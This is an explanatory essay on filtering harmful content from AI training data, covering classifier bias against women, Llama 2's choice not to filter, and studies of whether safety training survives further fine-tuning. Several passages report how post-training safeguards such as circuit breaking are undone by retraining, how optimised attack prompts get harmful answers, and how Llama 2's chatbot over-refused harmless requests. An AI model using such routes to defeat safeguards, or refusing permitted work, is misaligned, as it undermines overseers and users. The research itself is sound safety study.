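The safety filters generally removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. C4's word list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men, and for profanity-check the ratio was about four to one. A person's origin made less difference than their gender.

Some of this gap comes from real pornography. Among the Western women whom the safety filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common in the full sample. The test doesn't show how large the gap would be without such pages. It also covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, and it counts the people who appear in the text, who may not be the people who wrote it.

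The safety filters changed women's share of mentions only slightly across the whole dataset. C4's word list had the largest effect, lowering it from 21.5% to 21.2%. The quality filters removed mentions of men more often, so they slightly raised women's share. The one based on OpenWebText raised it to 24.7%.

However, the quality filters removed far more mentions of every group. In an average sample, C4's word list removed about 1,100 mentions of women, while the OpenWebText filter removed about 9,100. GPT-3's developers used a filter like this, and such filters remain common because they can make models more capable. A developer who uses quality filters but rejects safety labels because they remove mentions of women needs another reason for treating the two differently.

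### Image filters

Image classifiers make similar mistakes. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three common classifiers and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. They also made more mistakes on people with lighter skin and on younger people. If LAION's classifier has the same bias against women, Stability AI's strict filter would have removed ordinary pictures of women more often than those of men.

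Classifiers also wrongly flag nudity in art. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) reports a test of three classifiers on artworks, all of which the researchers counted as safe. The classifiers wrongly flagged contemporary art that had been censored online significantly more often than paintings from WikiArt, a large online collection. Results also differed considerably between classifiers, perhaps because their developers had trained them on different pictures.

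A large share of flagged pictures can be mistakes. *DiffusionDB* (2022), which describes a collection of pictures that people made with Stable Diffusion, reports a check of 5,000 pictures by hand. Only 31.5% of those that a detector flagged as sexual were sexual. The detector found 97% of the sexual pictures by one calculation and 30% by an adjusted one, so it is unclear how many it missed. Results on generated pictures may not hold for photographs from the web.

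Other evidence shows that such detectors miss sexual pictures. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) cites an earlier comparison in which an NSFW detector missed pictures that human raters had marked. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) found many pictures from pornographic websites in DataComp's pool, even though DataComp's organisers had removed flagged pictures before publishing the pool.

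Hong and colleagues mainly studied a quality filter that uses CLIP to check pictures against their captions, as LAION had done to select its data. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) had already warned that CLIP's known offensive associations could carry over into the data it selects.

Researchers used CLIP to filter 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, keeping the 30% that matched best. The filter removed pairs whose captions had words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" more often than pairs whose captions mentioned other groups. It kept 48% of pairs with English captions, and it kept pairs in other Western languages more often than those in non-Western ones. This is unsurprising, since CLIP had learned mainly from English captions.

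To study gender, the team ran Amazon's face recognition software on 100,000 pictures and examined about 11,000 that contained a single face. The software classified 42% more of these faces as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more after filtering. The filter kept about 29% of the pictures of men and 25% of those of women. A second way of estimating gender gave similar results, but both are guesses based on appearance. The gap doesn't prove that CLIP rejected pictures because they showed women, since the captions on some websites may be worse.

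Developers who ignored LAION's safety scores still used data that a CLIP filter had selected, so leaving the safety labels unused didn't avoid this kind of selection. For both text and images, developers have accepted quality filters that remove much more data than the safety filters they avoid, and that also exclude some groups more than others.

### Have newer classifiers reduced the errors?

A developer who finds labeling errors can improve the labels instead of giving up on filtering. Mendu and colleagues tried to do this by separating pages that discuss a harmful subject from pages that promote harm. An article on suicide prevention belongs in the first group and should stay in the data, even though it shares words with pages that encourage suicide.

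They had two experts label 491 web pages and compared GPT-4o, following detailed written instructions, with Perspective.

| Classifier and type of harm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, all harms | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4o, all harms | 87% | 79% |
| GPT-4o, sexual content | 89% | 87% |
| GPT-4o, hate and violence | 73% | 61% |

GPT-4o missed about a fifth of the harmful pages, while Perspective missed nearly half. The team had refined GPT-4o's instructions to do well on these pages, so the result probably overstates its accuracy. On a separate test set published by OpenAI, GPT-4o again missed far fewer harmful texts than Perspective, but its precision was lower, at 72% against 82%. Precision would probably be lower still on the web, where harmful pages are much rarer.

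GPT-4o still had difficulty with hate, often confusing news reports that quoted hateful statements with pages that endorsed them. The team also trained a small, cheaper classifier to imitate GPT-4o's grades. On hate and violence, this classifier found only 44% of the pages that GPT-4o had marked as harmful, and 41% of the pages it flagged were ones that GPT-4o had not.

Classifiers can also repeat the errors of word lists. *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (Tillmann, Trivedi and Bhattacharjee, 2024) describes IBM's classifiers for 11 languages. For some languages, IBM's team treated sentences containing words from a list as examples of abuse and sentences without them as harmless. A classifier trained this way may learn to flag the same medical and legal text as a word list. The team later had people remove false positives from some of the training data.

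Progress on images is harder to judge. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, part of its software for preparing training data, still uses a small network on CLIP embeddings, as LAION's did in 2022. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* reports that classifiers, including newer general models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, missed between 4.1% and 36% of a set of artificial sexual pictures.

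Developers can limit the damage from wrong labels by filtering more cautiously. IBM's researchers suggest discarding a document only when enough of its sentences score as abusive, so that a whole news report isn't discarded because of one quoted insult. Removing only the flagged sentences, as Dolma's developers did, or sampling doubtful pages less often would also keep more harmless text.

Developers can also check a classifier for bias before they filter, by scoring matched tweets like those Xu and colleagues used to see whether it rates one dialect as more toxic. If it does, they could raise the threshold for that dialect, retrain the classifier or have people review the flagged pages. DeepMind's team thought less biased classifiers might avoid the trade-off between reducing toxicity and serving minorities, though Xu and colleagues cautioned that methods for correcting such bias were still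 far from perfect.

Label error is therefore a good reason not to delete every page that contains one listed word, or every page with a toxicity score above 0.05. It is a weaker reason to keep pictures that a classifier rates 99% likely to be pornographic, or pages from a blocklist whose largest entries someone has checked. Developers have more reason to be cautious with hate speech, because even the newer classifiers make many mistakes on it. Mendu and colleagues don't report error rates by dialect or group and didn't train a language model on their filtered data, so their results don't show whether better overall accuracy has made filtering fairer.

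## Can safety training after pretraining replace filtering?

Developers who distrust the labels, or fear that filtering will make the model less capable, can train on all the data and rely on post-training to control what the finished model writes. The argument for this approach is that a model trained on harmful text recognises it better, so developers can more easily train the model not to write it, and that this training holds when people use the model. If all of this is true, filtering is unnecessary and may make the finished model less safe.

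In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, the most heavily filtered models were the worst at detecting hate speech, which supports the claim that filtering makes models worse at recognising abuse. But a model that recognises abuse perfectly might still write it, and training that suppresses a behaviour may leave the underlying ability in place, so someone else could bring the behaviour back.

### Meta's decision on Llama 2

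Llama 2 is a family of language models that Meta released for download as both base models and chatbots. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that Meta trained the models on two trillion tokens of public text. The company left out some websites that held a lot of personal information but did not remove toxic text.

Meta scored the text for toxicity by running a classifier called HateBERT on every line of the English documents in a random tenth of the data, then averaging the scores for each document. About 0.2% of documents scored 0.5 or higher. Because of the averaging, a long page with one highly toxic paragraph could still get a low score. Meta published the result and used the scores only to describe the data.

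Touvron and colleagues give three reasons for keeping the toxic text. A model trained on it is useful for more tasks, such as detecting hate speech. Too much filtering can accidentally remove text about some demographic groups. And the chatbots could learn safe behaviour from fewer examples.

These are stronger reasons to avoid a heavy filter than a light one. If toxic documents were of average length, filtering at a threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 4 billion of the two trillion tokens. Removing them might not have achieved much, either. When Longpre and colleagues removed the most toxic 2% of C4, their model's toxic output didn't change. The two teams used different classifiers, but Meta's decision probably neither helped nor harmed its base models much.

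Touvron and colleagues also report that models trained on less filtered text needed fewer safety examples. This claim matters most to the argument, but they give no figures for it.

Post-training greatly reduced the models' toxic output. On ToxiGen, a test with prompts about minority groups, the largest base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time. The chatbot made from it did so 0.01% of the time, and none of the four chatbots exceeded 0.02%. By comparison, the strictest filter that Longpre and colleagues tried only halved their model's toxic output.

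The chatbots did less well against people who were trying to provoke them. Human raters found violations in roughly 4% of the 34-billion-parameter chatbot's answers to about 2,000 prompts written for that purpose. The training also took a lot of work, with about 100,000 safety examples in the reinforcement learning stage alone and more than 350 people searching for failures. As Meta added safety examples, the chatbot refused more harmless requests, especially ones that only look dangerous, such as one for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

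Someone also has to do the post-training. Touvron and colleagues advise developers to use the base models carefully and to deploy them only after significant safety tuning. Meta released the base models too, so whoever downloaded them decided whether to follow that advice.

### What changed after Llama 2

Meta filtered the data for its next models more strictly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes filters that removed websites likely to contain unsafe content, sites ranked as harmful under Meta's safety standards, and known adult sites. To find adult sites missing from its blocklists, Meta also counted "dirty words", as C4's developers had. It applied similar filters to text in other languages.

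The description of these filters gives no reason for the change. Most of the filters work on whole websites, so, like RefinedWeb's filter, they would catch pornography far better than hateful text. Meta may have kept its view about toxic language while giving up its wider policy of not filtering.

Other developers have combined filtering with post-training. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that Google did "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data and then used post-training to steer the finished models away from undesirable behaviour. Google wanted the filtering to make both the base and finished models less likely to produce harmful content.

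The 2026 *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar combination. After filtering the data, Beam's developers trained one copy of the model for general ability and another for safety, then trained the final model to imitate both. None of these reports measures how much filtering contributed beyond post-training, so they don't show whether both steps are necessary.

### Does toxic text make a model easier to control?

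The best experimental support for Meta's reasoning is *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, which Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard published two years after Llama 2. Their explanation starts with how a language model turns text into long lists of numbers, where researchers can often find a direction that corresponds to a concept such as toxicity. A model has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap.

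If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1, they define its entanglement as the largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it points the same way as another or exactly the opposite way. If the direction for toxicity were close to the one for slang, for example, suppressing toxicity would also make the model worse at writing slang.

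Li and colleagues first trained a tiny model with four dimensions on 12 artificial patterns. The patterns they made rare in the training data became more entangled than the rest, but less so as they added examples. They reasoned that a language model trained on filtered text might store toxicity in a similarly entangled way, making it hard to suppress without damaging something else.

They then trained versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters. They kept the amount of text from C4 constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that 4chan made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the mixture. The total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

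To look for the concept of toxicity inside the models, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the activity of each attention head, a small unit that combines information from different words. The classifiers had to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. Their average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the model trained on none. But the 4chan model had more heads with especially accurate classifiers, and those heads are the most useful for steering.

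The researchers tested steering, which changes a model's activity while it writes, by shifting the 30 selected heads away from the toxic direction at three different strengths. They also tried asking the model to be respectful, fine-tuning it on example answers, and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan. Toxicity is the Perspective score, from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

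| Treatment | ToxiGen toxicity, C4 only | ToxiGen toxicity, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Request in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
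| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model without any treatment, but always less toxic when both received the same treatment. However, medium and strong steering damaged the 4chan model more. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model, which did about equal damage. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

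Preference training supports the claim better, since it lowered toxicity much more in the 4chan model with almost no extra downside. After fine-tuning on examples, the 4chan model was only slightly less toxic than the C4 model. Both kinds of training used general-purpose data, so neither is a test of the kind of safety training that Meta gave its chatbots.

The researchers also attacked the models with prompts that an algorithm had optimised to produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded on about 80% of requests to both models. Strong steering reduced this to 46% of 200 requests for the C4 model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance.

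These results are hard to apply to a decision like Meta's because the amounts of toxic text are so different. The smallest amount of 4chan added was 5% of the data, while HateBERT flagged 0.2% of the documents in Llama 2's. Mendu and colleagues found that about 0.3% of C4's pages promoted hate or violence, so the supposedly clean model may have been trained on about the same proportion of toxic text as Llama 2. Taken literally, the experiment supports adding abuse to the training data, but it doesn't show that removing toxic text that makes up a fraction of a percent of the data would make a model harder to control.

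When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again, though it stayed below that of the C4 model. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens might need a very different share, or none.

### Does the safety training last?

Companies often train a finished chatbot further on their own material. To test how this affects safety training, Maini and colleagues gave several 1.7-billion-parameter models ordinary safety training and then trained them on school mathematics problems. The models rarely complied with harmful requests before the mathematics training. Afterwards, the model pretrained on unfiltered web text complied with 38.8% of them, almost four times as often as before, because the safety training had hidden the behaviour without removing it.

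Filtering alone did even worse. A model pretrained only on the pages with the safest grade complied with 43.8% of harmful requests after the same mathematics training. Maini and colleagues suggest that it hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe text because it had never seen any. When they added rewritten harmful pages, refusals and moral lessons to the pretraining data, the figure fell to 20.0%. These results are consistent with Li and colleagues' view that deleting bad examples can backfire, but they also show that the choice of pretraining data still matters after post-training.

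*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also found that pretraining affects how well safety training lasts. It compared models whose last 500 million tokens of pretraining were either ordinary web text or safety-related text. During later preference training, the models trained on safety text lost less of their tendency to refuse harmful requests. The safety collection contained only 219 million tokens, and training on it once gave most of the benefit.

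### What happened when a model never learned the subject

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on a different kind of material, scientific knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens that included more science and instructions.

A language model built the blocklist by picking out 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers that experts had marked as relevant to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the web text. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was irrelevant. A second filter used the same blocklist for the web text but added the classifier in the last phase to keep harmless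 documents that the blocklist had flagged.

They measured what the models had learned with biology questions from WMDP, which Chen and colleagues also used. Many of its questions are easy to guess, and someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46%. The team therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version that hid the choices and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

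| Test | No filter | Blocklist throughout | Classifier added in last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, choices shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Threat-related biology, choices hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU exam questions | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did little or no better than guessing when the choices were hidden. Their general scores barely changed, except that the model with the gentler filter improved by seven points on LAMBADA. In a summary of the project, O'Brien and colleagues write that they were surprised by how little the filters affected unrelated knowledge, and that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

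They compared the filters with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. At first, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. They then trained all the models on the threat-related papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models with circuit breaking soon regained the knowledge of the unfiltered model, while the filtered models improved but stayed behind it.

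Even training the models on harmless Wikipedia text quickly stopped circuit breaking from working, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on threat-related biology. Someone adapting a model to an innocent task could therefore remove the post-training safeguard by accident, but would not teach a filtered model the dangerous material left out of its training data.

Ten thousand steps is little protection in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

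Rathi and Radford repeated the comparison in 2026 with medical knowledge, smaller models and a different post-training method, which tries to make a model forget a subject. For their largest model, undoing their strictest token filter took 13 times as much medical text as undoing the post-training method. Undoing a document filter, the kind that O'Brien and colleagues used, took only 1.5 times as much. Maiwald and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that filtering takes orders of magnitude more computation to undo, which overstates the advantage of document filters, at least in the medical experiment.

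Filtering also failed to stop models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of threat-related papers. When they put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. A model with a search tool could find such text. Circuit breaking worked better than filtering against this, and combining the two gave the best protection across most attacks. None of the defenses they tried worked when the model was retrained and then given the abstract with each question.

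Their models were also far from finished products, since they had no conversational training. The tests measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

### Offensive behaviour and dangerous knowledge

Maini and colleagues found that filtering made a model easier to misuse, while O'Brien and colleagues found that it made misuse harder. O'Brien and colleagues think the results differ because the two teams removed different kinds of content. A model can be abusive or willing to help with a crime without knowing any precise facts, but it learns detailed scientific knowledge from a few documents that a filter can remove.

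This is a hypothesis, but they found some support for it. When they attacked the models that Maini and colleagues had published, the filtered versions did not consistently resist retraining better than the unfiltered ones.

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model needs to know a subject before it can learn to refuse questions about it. They trained chat models to refuse health questions but answer other requests. The model with the strictest token filter refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. The model with document filtering refused other requests almost as often as health questions.

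So a model doesn't always have to read harmful material to learn to refuse it, at least when the subject has its own vocabulary, as medicine does but insults mostly don't. The poor result for document filtering is a reason for caution about copying O'Brien and colleagues' method. Their models had no refusal training, and might also have learned to refuse poorly if they had.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, agrees that the filtered models never acquired the dangerous information, whereas post-training may suppress a behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge. None of these 2026 works repeats the 4chan experiment on a larger model, so the evidence that training on toxic text helps reduce toxic behaviour still comes from small models.

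Image generators seem to behave more like the toxicity experiments. In *No Safe Dose*, filtering out unsafe pictures had almost no effect on image quality, but later training on only safe pictures made every model produce more unsafe ones, including the models pretrained on fully filtered data. The opposite happened when O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on Wikipedia. An image generator can combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture, so there may be no separate body of knowledge for a filter to withhold.

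### Closed and downloadable models

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can screen requests and answers, and retrain the model when it finds a failure. It can also prevent outsiders from altering the model, so its safety training doesn't have to survive hostile retraining. Post-training may therefore be enough for offensive language, and without filtering, the model can still recognise abuse.

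Dangerous knowledge is a harder case, because some users will find prompts that get past both the safety training and the screening. O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering would still help, since a model can't reveal information it never learned. They also suggest that the weakness they found could be useful. A company could filter dangerous biology out of its model's training data, then give trusted researchers access to a database of the removed papers, which the model could read when answering their questions.

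Filtering out dangerous knowledge is most valuable for models that people can download, because the developer can't recall them and users can skip or undo the post-training. Some developers of biological models already filter their data. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out many viral proteins.

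A toxicity filter protects much less against deliberate misuse of a downloadable model. Expert papers on biological threats are expensive to collect, but abusive text is free, and anyone who wants a hateful model can train one on posts from a forum like 4chan. The filter can still help people who don't intend to misuse the base model, if it removes enough text to change what the model writes.

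## Who decides whether the labels are applied?

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so only the organisation that publishes a dataset or the developer that trains on it can apply the labels. A company that builds an app on the finished model can block some prompts and outputs, but it can't remove anything from the training data. When different organisations do these jobs, each may expect another to deal with the harmful items.

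LAION let users of its dataset decide whether to apply the labels. Stable Diffusion 1's developers trained the model on the flagged pictures and relied on a safety checker that anyone running the model could switch off. People who built websites on the model decided what their visitors could generate.

LAION also left some decisions to the websites that hosted the pictures. Its dataset contains links, not picture files. In the dataset's datasheet, a set of standard questions and answers, Schuhmann and colleagues advised people who found sensitive pictures of themselves to ask the hosting website to delete them. Deleting a picture would break LAION's link to it. People could also ask LAION to remove the link.

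Academic ethics review put little pressure on LAION to filter. The University of Washington's office for research on human subjects told the team it didn't need approval, because the data was public and the researchers had no contact with the people pictured. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, found no serious problems.

Salvaggio argues in *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI* (2024) that companies should be responsible for the data behind the models they release, just as an airline should be responsible for the fuel in its planes. He points out that independent researchers, not AI companies, found the abuse material in LAION-5B. They could find it only because the dataset was public, and several websites took down their tools for searching it after the Stanford report. If the law held only the publishers of datasets responsible,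 developers might keep their data secret.

### Why dataset makers tag items instead of removing them

Schuhmann and colleagues at LAION kept the offensive pictures in LAION-5B mainly so that safety researchers could study them and others could develop better ways of cleaning data. They also noted that classifiers make mistakes and that people from different cultures disagree about what is offensive. They described the dataset as a research artefact, not a finished product.

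These are good reasons to keep a full version available to researchers, but not to give it to every developer by default. LAION later published Re-LAION-5B in full and filtered versions, so researchers can use the full data and other developers have a ready-made safe subset.

The datasheet left the decision about the original dataset entirely to its users. It said that during training, users "may check the sample's boolean flags" to decide whether to use a picture. The files contained scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no flags, so users first had to choose a threshold. The team also said it had no recommended splits of the data.

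Schuhmann and colleagues were much firmer about products. They wrote in the datasheet that "under no circumstance" should anyone put a model into production using the dataset as it stood, and they didn't consider it ready even with the tagged pictures removed. A company building a product therefore had to clean the data further, but the datasheet gave no standard for when it would be clean enough.

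This warning was only advice. LAION released its links and scores under CC-BY-4.0, which allows commercial use. Stability AI had helped pay for the dataset and later supported the training of Stable Diffusion, so it probably knew about the labels. Schuhmann and colleagues cited Stable Diffusion in their paper as evidence that the dataset was useful.

RedPajama-V2's creators had a different reason. They wanted one collection that developers could filter in many ways, "rather than prescribing what constitutes a high-quality dataset". With the published scores, a developer could recreate an older dataset such as C4 or try a new combination of filters without processing the web pages again.

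This makes sense for disputed questions of quality, such as how much repetition to allow. But Weber and colleagues also wrote that harmful and offensive web content "needs to be addressed". They provided two labels for such content and left developers to decide whether and how to use them.

### Reasons that developers have given

Developers have described some of the influences on their filtering, and the best documented is their habit of copying earlier methods. eBay, for example, chose its thresholds to match RefinedWeb.

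Weber and colleagues, who built RedPajama-V1, followed Meta's description of LLaMA's training data even more closely. Meta had used a quality classifier on its Common Crawl text but gave no details of it. The team trained its own classifier and removed pages that scored below 0.25, which left about as much text as Meta had used.

Copying can spread a safety filter, as it did at eBay, or the lack of one, as it apparently did with most of RedPajama-V1's web text. The RedPajama-V1 team departed from Meta's recipe in one case, when it took down Books3, a collection of books that Meta had used, because of copyright issues. Legal risk could therefore be reason enough to depart from the original, but toxic text apparently didn't carry the same risk.

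Developers also want to compare their models with earlier ones. Schuhmann and colleagues trained CLIP models on 400 million image-text pairs because OpenAI had used that number, and they copied OpenAI's training settings. But they don't give this comparison as their reason for not filtering, and they could have replaced any pairs they removed, since billions were available. BigScience also wanted such a comparison and still filtered its data.

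A shortage of data is a documented reason for lenient filtering of text, as with Dolma's choice of threshold.

This reason is much weaker for pictures. Schuhmann and colleagues concluded that even rather strict filtering of LAION-5B would leave enough data to train strong specialised models. They trained two CLIP models for the same length of time, one on 2.3 billion pairs and the other on 400 million. The first classified 75.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly and the second 73.9%. Since using less than a fifth as many pairs lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, removing the 3% flagged as unsafe would probably have made little difference.

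Users can also influence filtering. In one well-documented case, Stability AI relaxed its filter after customers complained. This helps explain why a company might weaken a filter it already uses, but not why the first version's developers left the score unused before most customers had seen the model.

### Reasons inferred from what developers did

Other explanations are plausible, but developers haven't confirmed them. One is that people tend to use a dataset as downloaded. Removing harmful items from LAION-5B or RedPajama-V2 took extra work, while DataComp and Dolma came already filtered.

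This explanation fits many of the recorded cases, but not Stable Diffusion 1. Its developers were already selecting training images by other scores, so also using a safety score can't have been very difficult.

Benchmarks may better explain that choice. Schuhmann and colleagues judged their CLIP models mainly by accuracy, averaged over 35 tasks in one comparison. Weber and colleagues selected tests that gave clear results even for small models, and none of these measured toxic output. A developer who used such tests to choose a filter would have seen the small drop in question-answering performance that Longpre and colleagues found, but not the much larger fall in toxic output.

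It is well documented that these benchmarks don't measure harm, but their effect on decisions about safety labels is inferred. Better measurement also wouldn't always lead to filtering. Meta measured the toxicity of Llama 2's training data and output, and still chose not to filter out the toxic text.

Labels may also go unused because careful work on data earns little credit. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who built AI systems in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Most worked in fields where mistakes can hurt people, such as health care and road safety.

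The title is a quotation from one of the interviews. Interviewees told the researchers that work on models brought prestige, publications and better jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and rarely rewarded. Many worked under deadlines that left little time for data quality. Clients expected high performance but gave little attention to safety or to how the team had achieved that performance, and some teams tuned their models to look good in demonstrations.

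The researchers looked for "data cascades", in which an early problem with data causes further problems later. Of the people they interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one. In one example, developers used very clean images to train a system to detect eye disease, and it failed in use when images had specks of dust. Poor documentation between organisations caused problems for 20.8% of interviewees, some of whom had to throw away part or all of a dataset.

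These interviews took place in 2020 and mostly concerned small, specialised datasets, so they are only indirect evidence about companies that train on billions of web pages. Developers of image generators may also have less reason to fix their data. Dusty pictures eventually make an eye-disease detector fail, but unfiltered pornography may not lower an image generator's scores.

### What happens to warnings after release

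Even a clear warning may not reach the people who use a dataset. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined 946 papers that cited any of three collections of pictures of people, or datasets and models derived from them. The creators of two of the collections, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had withdrawn them in 2019 after criticism over privacy and how others were using the pictures.

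Researchers kept using MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after the datasets were withdrawn. In a sample of about a fifth of the relevant papers, Peng and colleagues found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers published in 2020. Most of these researchers used a derived version that was still available, and the datasets' creators hadn't clearly told people to stop. Peng and colleagues also counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal, many of them at leading conferences, in their blog post *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*.

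Restrictions also got lost when people built on the data. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research. Peng and colleagues found 21 public code repositories offering models trained on it, and only three repeated that restriction. People asked in online forums whether such licences covered trained models, and one person replied that nearly everyone assumed they didn't, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did".

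Safety labels can get lost in the same way. When someone makes a smaller dataset from a labelled one, it keeps the labels only if that person copies them. Outsiders can't tell from the description of LAION's second aesthetic collection, for example, whether it kept the safety filter of the first. The comparison with the withdrawn datasets is imperfect, because their users kept working with data that its creators had taken offline, while LAION published the flagged pictures on purpose.

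Peng and colleagues want dataset creators, conferences and users to share responsibility for a dataset throughout its life. A commentary on withdrawn datasets in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* discusses giving this responsibility to an independent organisation. The commentary predicts that such an organisation would be hard to fund, because universities reward new results more than maintenance.

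It is harder to establish whether developers read a dataset's documentation, because most studies count only what its creators wrote. On Hugging Face, a large website for sharing models and data, each dataset can have a descriptive page called a dataset card. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that only 1,925 of the site's 6,758 datasets had any text on their cards in July 2022.

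Popular datasets have much more complete documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) analyzed 7,433 dataset cards and found that 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had filled in every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. But the cards of the most downloaded datasets devoted about 70% of their length to describing the data and its structure, leaving the rest for everything else, including advice on how to use the data.

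A more recent paper, *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), cites studies showing that such documents are often incomplete or inconsistent and that organisations have little incentive to write them. None of these findings shows how often developers trained on harmful data because they hadn't read a warning. LAION-5B's creators described both the labels and the risks at length, so missing documentation wasn't the problem in that case.

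### What the rules require in late 2026

The main rules on training data in Europe and California require developers to disclose what they did, but none requires them to apply a dataset's safety labels.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Is filtering compulsory? | What must they disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summary | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | No | Main data sources and measures against illegal content |
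| EU technical documentation | The same providers, except for most open-source models | No | Methods of cleaning and filtering, to the regulator on request |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Companies that sign it and have the most advanced models | No, but it is one of the suggested measures | Risk assessments and safety measures, to the regulator |
| California's Assembly Bill 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | No | Whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why |

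The EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Developers of open-source models must complete it too, but an organisation that only publishes a dataset does not, because the requirement applies to model providers.

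Companies must name every public dataset that supplied more than 3% of their public data of a given type, such as text or images. If they used only part of a dataset, they must describe in general terms how they chose that part. They must also describe any measures they took to remove illegal content. The Commission calls such measures "advisable" when the data is likely to contain illegal material, and mentions child sexual abuse material and terrorist content.

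Most pornography and many insults are legal, so the template's section on illegal content doesn't cover them. The template also doesn't require developers to give thresholds or the share of data removed, partly to protect trade secrets. If these rules had applied to Stable Diffusion 1, its developers would have had to name LAION's dataset. But they could probably have described their selection by mentioning picture size, watermarks and visual appeal, without saying that they hadn't used the sexual-content score.

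The summary could still make unused labels easier to find. Once a company names a public dataset, outsiders can look up which labels came with it and ask what the company did with them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that fail to publish a summary risk a fine of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, but companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

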